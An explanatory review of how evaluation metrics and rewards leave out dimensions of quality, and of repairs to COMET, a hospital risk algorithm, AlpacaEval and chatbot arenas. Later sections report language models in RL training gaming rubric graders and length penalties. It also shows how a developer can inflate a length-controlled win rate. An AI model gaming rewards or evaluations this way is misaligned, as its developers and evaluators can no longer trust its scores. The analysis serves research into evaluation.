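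The theorem doesn't imply that evaluators should leave an incomplete score alone. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, calls the result purely negative, a warning against applying ideal rules one at a time. He rejects the idea that policymakers must do nothing until they have solved the whole problem. The economist Ng argues that people who don't know how distortions elsewhere affect their case should follow the ideal rule anyway. Lipsey replies that Ng's proof works only if the rule already holds everywhere, and that from any other starting point a small change made in complete ignorance does harm on average.

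Suppose the value of setting a weight to $x$ is $-(x-m)^2$, where the best weight $m$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the current weight is 0. Moving to 0.5 gains 0.75 if $m$ is 1 and loses 1.25 if $m$ is −1. The expected change is −0.25, a net loss, because the value falls faster the further the weight is from $m$. But evaluators usually know more than this. If users constantly complain about missing documentation and never about readability, an evaluator has some evidence about which way to move the weight, and can check a sample of the code for readability afterwards.

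### All the dimensions at the wrong rates

Scoring readability too would remove the problem in the coding example, but only if its weight were about right. In the recommendation example, suppose the designers already score A + B + C and add well-being with a weight of $w$. The final true value is

$$\frac{10\,(3+w)}{\sqrt{3+w^2}}$$

The correct weight of 1 gives a result of 20, and a weight of 2 still gives 18.9, so the designers have a fair margin for error. At a weight of 3 the result is 17.3, the same as leaving well-being out. A weight of 10 gives 12.8, which is worse than scoring only A and B.

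In the restaurant example from Cross and colleagues, cheaper ingredients allow more meals but satisfy customers less, and the wrong exchange rate leads to the worst point on the frontier. Their theorem allows exchange rates to vary from state to state. Suppose meals $m$ and satisfaction $s$ must satisfy $m^2 + s^2 \le 100$, true value is $m + s$, and the score is

$$m + \frac{s^3}{1000}$$

This score always rises when satisfaction rises. But when satisfaction is close to zero, a little more adds almost nothing to the score, so serving more meals is always the better use of resources. The optimiser ends with 10 units of meals and no satisfaction, worth 10. Every other frontier point is worth at least 10, and the best is worth 14.1.

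Cross and colleagues note that the damage depends heavily on which states are possible. The worst point on the frontier may be much better than the worst possible state. Optimisation can reach the worst possible state only if that state lies on the frontier. They give a diamond-shaped example of this, but don't consider such cases very natural.

Cross and colleagues leave open how likely such proxies are. An estimate would require a probability for each formula that training might produce. They suggest giving simpler formulas higher probabilities, but the estimate would then depend on the language used to describe the formulas. The cubic formula above is only an illustration, and a designer would be unlikely to write it by accident. A reward model might still learn something similar if its raters saw few meals that customers hated, because the data would contain little information about how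 much satisfaction matters at the bottom of the scale.

### Is distortion unavoidable?

Wang and Huang draw broader conclusions from their model than the coding example requires. In Proposition 1, they claim that any agent whose evaluation covers only some of the dimensions will generally put less than the ideal effort into the uncovered ones, and that the result will be worse than the best possible. They describe this as inevitable whatever the training method or evaluation design.

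The proof is that an unscored dimension keeps only $1-\lambda$ of its true weight, while every scored dimension keeps the same fraction of its own and gains some weight from the score. Because total effort is fixed, the unscored dimensions get at most their ideal amount, and usually less.

This relies on the score giving no weight to the dimensions it leaves out, but a holistic judge might give at least some weight to everything. Wang and Huang reply that a judge who produces one number provides only one dimension of feedback, however much the judge considered. But a single number can depend on several dimensions. A + B + C + D is one number, and optimising it leads to the best state. A single number does make it hard to find out what went wrong, and a holistic judge may weight the dimensions badly, but neither problem means that the score leaves a dimension out.

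The model also holds total effort fixed, so Proposition 1 compares the agent with the best possible use of the same effort (Neth calls the shortfall ideal proxy loss). It doesn't show that people would have been better off without the score. In the model, an agent with no score would divide its effort perfectly, so evaluation can't help. Real training also makes models more capable, and that gain could easily outweigh a poor division of effort. In the square-root example, an agent scored only on speed falls just 3% short of the best.

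The model also assumes that each dimension depends only on the effort spent on it. Wang and Huang accept that the same effort can improve more than one dimension, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it, as long as some unscored dimension isn't perfectly correlated with the scored ones. That is plausible, but the remaining distortion could be too small to matter.

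They also propose predicting distortion before deployment by dividing each dimension's effective weight by its true weight. According to their corollary, a scored dimension gets too little effort if its weight in the score is below its true weight. The coding example contradicts this. If the developers give documentation a weight of 0.5 in the score, half its true weight, it still gets 23% of the effort, which is more than its ideal share of 20%. A dimension's ratio matters only relative to the average ratio, and leaving out readability lowers that average.

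### More tools, less coverage

Wang and Huang's other main claim is that evaluation covers a shrinking share of what matters as an agent gains more tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, which is whether the agent uses it properly, and that some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is suitable input for the other. With $T$ tools, the number of dimensions is at least

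$$N(T) = T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs that interact. They also assume that each measured dimension costs at least a fixed amount, and that the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Coverage must then approach zero.

For example, suppose every pair of tools interacts and evaluators can use at most ten measures per tool. Ten tools create 55 dimensions, so 100 measures are more than enough. With 100 tools, 1,000 measures cover about 20% of the 5,050 dimensions. With 1,000 tools, coverage falls to about 2%.

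Wang and Huang defend the budget assumption by arguing that connecting each new tool takes roughly the same work, while checking how it interacts with all the existing tools takes more work as the number of tools grows. This is reasonable if evaluators have to check each pair of tools separately. But an end-to-end test of whether the agent completed its task can catch failures in many interactions at once, although it won't identify them.

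The weaker assumption is that $\alpha$ stays constant, since it can shrink towards zero while every tool keeps interacting with others. If each tool interacts with 20 others however many there are, there are only $11T$ dimensions, and ten measures per tool cover 91% of them at any scale. Wang and Huang exclude $\alpha = 0$ because tools with no interactions would offer no advantage in combination, but that reason doesn't rule out a shrinking $\alpha$. The model also counts every dimension equally, so an interaction that almost never occurs lowers coverage as much as one that affects every task.

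Even if coverage does approach zero, the harm need not keep growing. Wang and Huang infer from Proposition 1 that it does, but the proposition proves only that distortion exists, not that it increases as coverage falls. In the coding example, raising coverage from one dimension to two increased the loss from 0.22 to 0.30. The average loss per dimension is greatest at about 44% coverage when there are many equally important dimensions, the same logarithmic returns and an agent that half follows the score. Below that coverage, the loss shrinks towards zero because a score that covers almost none of the dimensions diverts hardly any effort. The loss does grow as coverage falls if the score's total weight stays fixed and concentrates on fewer dimensions. Wang and Huang's claim therefore depends on how strongly developers reward the few dimensions they can measure, which their argument about numbers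 of tools does not establish.

For future work, they suggest testing this directly by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that no score covers.

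## What happened when missing terms were added to working metrics?

Evaluators who repair a real score don't know the true weights, and they often can't measure the missing dimension exactly. Researchers have documented three such repairs in detail: to a translation metric, to an algorithm that picks hospital patients for extra care, and to a chatbot leaderboard.

### Wrong numbers and names in translations

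COMET is a neural network that scores machine translations using the original sentence and a human translation, called the *reference*. Its developers trained XLM-R, a language model pre-trained on many languages, to predict people's ratings of earlier translations. COMET agrees with human judgement better than older metrics such as BLEU and chrF++, which measure how many words or characters a translation shares with the reference. But like a reward model, it has no list of criteria that anyone could check for omissions.

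Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for omissions by letting COMET choose the translations. For each sentence, they took these steps:

1. They sampled 100 translations at random from a translation model.
2. They used COMET to score each translation $h$ of the source $x$ against every sample $h_j$, as if the sample were the reference.
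3. They kept the translation with the highest average score,

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \text{COMET}(x, h, h_j)$$

This procedure puts optimisation pressure on the metric. A *blind spot* is a kind of error that leaves the score unchanged or nearly so. Translations with such an error will often win because they are slightly better in other ways. When Amrhein and Sennrich read the winning translations, they noticed wrong numbers and misspelt names, even though most of the samples had these details right. In one case, the year a musician left a band changed from 1970 in the German sentence to 1980 in the English translation.

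A manual check confirmed that about 7.2% of the numbers were wrong when COMET chose the translations, compared with 4.4% for BLEU and 4.6% for chrF++. The rate was 16.6% for a newer version of COMET trained on a more detailed kind of human rating.

An earlier test had not revealed the problem. The organisers of a 2021 competition between metrics compared correct translations with copies in which they had swapped a number, and COMET mostly scored the correct version higher. A weak response to numbers is enough to rank two otherwise identical translations correctly, but not two that differ in many ways. To measure this weakness, Amrhein and Sennrich altered one word at a time in a human translation. Changing a number lowered the average score by 0.037, changing a name by 0.068, and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232.

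COMET gives some weight to numbers and names, but too little. Nobody can raise that weight directly, because it is spread across the network's parameters, so Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on extra examples. They made about 61,000 synthetic examples by taking translations from the original training data, corrupting a number or a name in each, and lowering the human rating by a fixed penalty. They added these to the original 640,000 examples. The largest penalty they tried, 0.8 standard deviations, worked best.

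They repeated the selection experiment with the retrained metric. The table shows how many F1 points the chosen translations fell below human ones. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both missing and invented items. The human baseline is the reference translation for numbers and a second human translation for names.

| Metric used to choose | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
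|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMET | 2.90 | 4.32 | 8.40 | 23.49 |
| Retrained COMET | 0.59 | 3.29 | 7.25 | 17.18 |
| chrF++ | 2.02 | 0.03 | 6.14 | 15.22 |

Retraining COMET removed 80% of the shortfall for numbers in German-to-English translation but only 24% in the other direction. For names, it removed 14% and 27%. The 80% figure uses the human reference as the baseline. The translation model's ordinary output, chosen without COMET, matched more of the source's numbers than the reference did. Measured against that output, the German-to-English shortfall for numbers fell from 5.57 points to 3.26, a reduction of about 40%.

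The same repair looks much more successful on the one-word test. After retraining, changing a number lowered the score by 0.393 on average and changing a name by 0.343, slightly more than the 0.337 for an ordinary noun. Some errors, such as replacing a single digit, still had too small an effect. The retrained metric also still chose too many translations with wrong numbers and names, even though the averages alone suggest the problem was solved.

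The usual check on a new metric, its correlation with human ratings, wouldn't have revealed this blind spot either, because the correlation barely depends on whether the blind spot exists. COMET's average correlation with human ratings of translation systems rose by only 0.006 after the retraining, so the repair also didn't noticeably damage the rest of the metric.

Amrhein and Sennrich had suspected that COMET's training data contained too few errors of this kind. Retraining had only limited success, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation, and adding more synthetic examples made the results worse. They suggest that XLM-R learned very similar internal representations for different numbers, and for different rare words such as names, before it was trained to score translations, and that further training may not easily separate them. They didn't test this explanation directly. They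 also mention that human raters may not have penalized wrong numbers, in which case COMET would have learned to overlook them too.

### Newer translation metrics

COMET has other blind spots, some of which are easier to handle. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested the 2022 version on translations from English into Russian. Russian output scored 0.853 out of 1, and Ukrainian output from the same system scored 0.797. A fluent but unrelated Russian sentence scored only 0.463, and blank translations scored 0.316 rather than zero. They recommend checking the language of each translation with a separate program and setting the score to zero if the language is wrong or the translation is blank, which doesn't require retraining COMET.

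A 2025 competition on translating sentences with names in them, SemEval-2025 Task 2, also used a separate measurement. As *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) explains, the organisers calculated the share of names that each system translated correctly, then combined it with COMET using the harmonic mean:

$$\text{overall score} = \frac{2 \times \text{COMET} \times \text{name accuracy}}{\text{COMET} + \text{name accuracy}}$$

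A system with 90 for COMET and 30 for names would get 45 under this formula, while a simple average would give it 60. The extra term separated systems that COMET could not. The three approaches in the HausaNLP entry had similar COMET scores, but the one using Google's Gemini translated names better. Another entry, *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), found that GPT-4o with a basic prompt did poorly overall, mainly because of names, even though the sentences were short, simple questions. However, someone has to supply a list of correct names for every test sentence.

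The best recent evidence on the metrics themselves comes from *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), which left each translation alone and corrupted the reference, for example by replacing one painter's name with another's. A sound metric should then give the translation a lower score. But when names were swapped, xCOMET-XXL, a larger successor to COMET, gave a higher score in 27% of cases, and Google's MetricX-24-XXL did so in 23%. These rates rose to 38% and 30% in the texts with the fewest swapped names, which most resemble real errors in references. For the six other kinds of corruption, the rate was never above 14%.

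Kim and colleagues' conclusion that no metric detects a swapped name is too strong, since both of these metrics usually gave a lower score when a name was swapped. Scores from chrF, which only counts shared characters, rose by an average of 43 points out of 100 when names were swapped in the reference. A changed name can't make a reference that much more similar to a correct translation. The corrupted references, which GPT-5.5 wrote, may therefore have differed from the clean ones in other ways, and this could have affected the other metrics' scores too. The study also didn't test numbers, and a wrong name in the reference is not quite the same as a wrong name in the translation. The results make it likely that current metrics still respond too weakly to names, but they don't show how much metrics have improved since 2022.

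Kim and colleagues also tried to fix this by combining each metric with a reference-free version of it. Averaging the two changed nothing, because the reference-free score is the same whether the reference is clean or corrupted. Taking the lower of the two reduced xCOMET's failures from 38% to 21%, but it ignored the reference altogether in 55–80% of cases. This is consistent with the argument that new weights can't supply a measurement missing from all the existing scores.

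Names can also be inconsistent with each other even when each is correct on its own, and checking each name against a list wouldn't catch this. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) took texts about one person or thing and counted how many the translations seemed to describe. Systems that scored high on a reference-free version of COMET still often turned one into two, for instance by switching between masculine and feminine nouns.

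### Cost in place of medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. Cost was a proxy that correlated with need, since sicker patients cost more on average, and insurers already have the figures.

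Obermeyer and colleagues had a commercial algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the quantity it predicted, which outside researchers rarely see. They also had medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. At the median risk score, Black patients later incurred $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had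 to underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the lower cost to barriers such as transport and work commitments, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination.

To test repairs, they trained three new algorithms on the same inputs and changed only the quantity to predict. The table describes the patients whom each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile:

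| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The group also accounted for less of the spending, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might still prefer to predict cost. The inputs already included diagnoses and prescriptions, but an algorithm fitted to costs used them only to predict costs.

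The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a version that predicted an index combining health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The 84% figure may overstate how well the repair worked, because chronic conditions are part of what the study needed to measure but are also close to what the new index was designed to predict. A condition also enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the patients with the worst access to care may still look healthier than they are. Laboratory results are less affected by this problem, but the published check of the repaired index doesn't use them.

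A more famous figure from the study is the projected rise in the share of Black patients automatically identified for the programme, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation, not from a repaired algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation estimates the size of the problem, using health information that a real algorithm would have to predict.

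Doctors made the final decision about many patients, so they could have corrected the algorithm's mistakes, but they corrected few. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Random selection among patients with similar risk scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The day after the study appeared, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, which owns Optum. They asked the company to prove that the algorithm wasn't racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Optum said it appreciated the researchers' work but called their conclusion "misleading", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvements in a later version of the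 algorithm. The 84% figure is based on predictions on existing records and doesn't show that more Black patients later received help.

### Answers that win by being long

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of chatbots. A language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, and the chatbot's score is its *win rate*, the average probability that its answer is better. Its creators knew from the start that longer answers tended to win, but they didn't correct for this because the human raters they had studied showed a similar preference. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores just by making answers longer.

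In Messick's terms this is construct-irrelevant variance, since the score depended on something outside the target. The repair therefore had to measure length in order to remove its effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{chatbot wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

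Here $m$ is the chatbot, $b$ is the baseline, and the $\theta$ terms represent their general quality. $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ measures how much that difference affects the result. The tanh function flattens out, so making an already long answer longer has little effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions with the length term set to zero. If a chatbot equals the baseline in quality but its extra length contributes 0.8, it would win 69% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

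Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be either concise or detailed:

| Model and score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Across the tested models, the typical variation between the three prompts fell from 25% of a model's score to 10%. Some of the remaining variation may be deserved, since a request to be concise can also make an answer less complete. But in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

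The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This gain fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it is still informative. Arena voters may favour long answers themselves, so if removing the effect of length brings the judge closer to them, the judge was probably giving length more weight than they did.

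The repair created a new way to cheat. A developer can cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters and leave only the best ones at full length. The short answers lose, but the regression attributes those losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal lengths. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the original win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They then added a small penalty that limits how much the regression attributes to length, which reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the original win rate.

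### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena.ai, adopted a similar correction for its human votes. Its standard method gives each model a strength $\beta$, such that a larger difference in strength means a higher chance of winning. With *style control*, the formula also includes differences in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\right)$$

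Each $\Delta_f$ is the difference in one feature, either the answer's length or its number of headings, list items or bold phrases. The site estimates the $\gamma$ values from the votes and ranks models by $\beta$ alone. In the values it published in 2024, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and each of the others was 0.031 or less. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the site's default view since May 2025. *SciArena* (2025), which compares models on questions about scientific literature, also treats length and formatting as possible sources of bias.

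Style control can nearly erase a model's lead. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ten AI agents each turned the same base model into a chatbot, and visitors compared the results with the version made by NVIDIA, the base model's developer. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's version led the best agent-made version by 1,182 to 1,161 in the raw ratings, but only 1,095 to 1,094 with style control.

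Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, also uses style control by default. On its live leaderboard in July 2026, style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and dropped Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from the site on 116 models. Correcting for formatting, length and features of the language together moved 36 models by at least ten places.

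To check whether the corrected ranking was better, rather than just different, Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven tests of ability that don't use votes. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the rank correlation with all seven. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting and 0.635 after the full correction. The index had no matching results for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, and the differences for the formatting correction were small enough to be chance on all seven tests, so the evidence doesn't favour either ranking.

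Style control is hard to interpret because better models may also organise their answers better. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting tended to have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Style control removes a bias if headings and bold text merely impress voters, but it removes part of the quality that voters were judging if they make an answer easier to follow. Votes alone can't separate these explanations. Zilinskas and colleagues note that this would take an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content the same, and they recommend publishing rankings both with and without style control in the meantime.

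### How the repairs differ

| | COMET | Hospital algorithm | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people know about the problem? | Not until COMET chose translations | They knew it predicted cost, but not how this affected Black patients | Yes, from the start |
| Could they measure the missing quantity? | Numbers fairly well, names roughly | Partly, through diagnoses and laboratory tests | Length exactly, but not how much of its effect reflects quality |
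| Did anyone optimise the repaired score? | Yes, by choosing among 100 translations | Not in the published results | Yes, in deliberate attempts to raise it |

The hospital algorithm's 84% is the most impressive figure, but it comes from the least demanding test, because Optum calculated it before anyone had acted on the new risk scores. Patients can't easily change a chronic condition to raise their score, but a clinic that wanted more of its patients in the programme could record more diagnoses. COMET's 80% and 14% come from a test in which the retrained metric itself chose the translations. If Amrhein and Sennrich had relied on their one-word test, COMET's repair would have looked complete too. The percentages measure different things, so they can't show which repair was best, but they do show that a repair can look much better before anyone optimises the new score.

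Knowing about a problem early didn't make it easier to repair. AlpacaEval's creators could count every character of every answer, but they had to assume that chatbots should be compared at equal length, which won't suit an instruction that needs a long answer. Finding wrong numbers in translations took a special search, but a simple program can detect most of them by comparing the translation with the source. Amrhein and Sennrich used such a program to evaluate COMET, and it erred mainly by flagging harmless differences such as "3 pm" and "15:00". They didn't add its output to the score, but doing so, as the SemEval organisers did for names, would have penalised wrong numbers without the network having to learn to tell 1970 from 1980.

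Researchers have also started to use repaired scores as goals. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several methods of training chatbots on preferences, measures its progress by the length-controlled win rate. In the second stage of Huang and colleagues' experiment, each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and trained it further. The chatbot that improved most, made by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind, both with style control. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Answers of 61 tokens may well have been too short to be useful, so much of the gain could be real, but we can't tell from style control how much.

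## What happens when a repaired score trains a language model?

A leaderboard corrects for length after a chatbot has written its answers. If developers put the same correction into a training reward, the chatbot learns from it and may change in other ways too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these changes.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

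Their policy was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta. They trained it against an existing reward model using GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. To discourage long answers, they subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score $R$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. They did four training runs at each of three strengths (0, 4 and 8). At $\lambda = 8$, a 200-token answer loses 16 points.

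| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended trivia) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change.

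The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, where removing one bias from a reward moves the optimisation pressure to other features that correlate with the reward. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models then treat the lack of hedging as confidence.

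The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15. A model trained to be brief might lose accuracy for other reasons, such as skipping a step that helps it recall a fact.

It is also hard to predict which other behaviors training on a repaired score will change. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, which suggests that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But in the training experiment, they found no significant change in sycophancy.

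### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for instance by counting how often it prefers the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that moved it or one that overcorrected and lowered quality, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

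The reason is that the effect of training depends on the answers the policy itself tends to give. In the standard theory, training changes the policy's original probability $\pi_0$ of giving an answer $y$ to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy to its original behaviour. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length, confidence and accuracy, and these features follow a joint normal distribution in the policy's original answers. Removing a weight of $w$ on length then changes the average of any feature $j$ by

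$$\Delta_j = -\frac{w}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}(\text{length}, j)$$

The covariance is positive if longer answers tend to have more of feature $j$. If the policy's confident answers tend to be short, removing the reward for length or adding a length penalty makes the policy more confident.

Suppose only accuracy matters to users, and $w = \beta$. Four policies trained with the same corrected reward could turn out like this:

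| Outcome | Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias removed | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Bias removed, with a side effect | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Bias moved | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Overcorrected | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in all four rows, so any test on those answers gives the same result in each row. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, effort shifts because tasks compete for a worker's attention, whereas here the shift depends on which features occur together in the policy's own answers.

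Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of those four, this bias was larger than the original one. When the researchers used the corrected models to pick the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

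They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward, or at least using the reward to choose among the policy's answers, and then measuring both quality and the features that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with all of this evidence. Twelve reported better results from trained policies but didn't check a stated list of other features. Some of those methods may still have worked well without anyone collecting the evidence to show it.

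### Grader errors and rubric omissions

People can read a rubric, unlike a reward model, but a policy can still get an undeserved high score on one. The grader may wrongly mark a criterion as met, or the rubric may leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these causes with two comparisons.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92%. The panel took no part in the training.

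To find grader errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the grader and the panel apply the same rubric to the same answers, and looked at criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, all three panel judges rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

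Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, show that some graders often give credit to answers that don't meet a criterion. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 70%.

To find omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues kept the judges the same and took away the rubric. The result for the medical policy trained with the better grader was striking. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The judges also rated five qualities from 1 to 7:

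| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

One possible reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the share of the first kind of criterion that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

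Better grading helped but didn't solve this. In medicine, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95.

A judge without a rubric is also a proxy. It might miss a warning that a doctor would insist on, or score long answers lower just for their length. No clinicians compared the two sets of answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of subject and grader. But all three judges, which came from different companies, scored the changes in the same direction, and a fall in factual correctness is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

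Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell when to stop training without consulting a panel. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's rubric score peaked. The gap can show that a policy has stopped improving on the rubric, but not what the rubric omits, because the rubric is the standard of comparison.

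### Criteria that must hold together

Rubric training usually adds up the points for separate criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to this sum, because an answer that misses the one decision that matters can regain the points with easy material that nobody asked for. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a policy trained this way replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, including one that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

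The proposed repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns points only if the answer meets all its criteria:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. Suppose a group contains three criteria worth one point each. An answer that meets two of them gets two points under the ordinary sum but none under the joint rule.

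The joint rule also changes which improvements raise the score most. If the policy meets each of the other two criteria half the time, independently, a small improvement on the third raises the expected score by 3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, times as much as under the sum. If it meets the others 90% of the time, the same improvement raises the score by 2.43 times as much. The policy therefore gains more from completing a nearly finished stage than from meeting isolated criteria.

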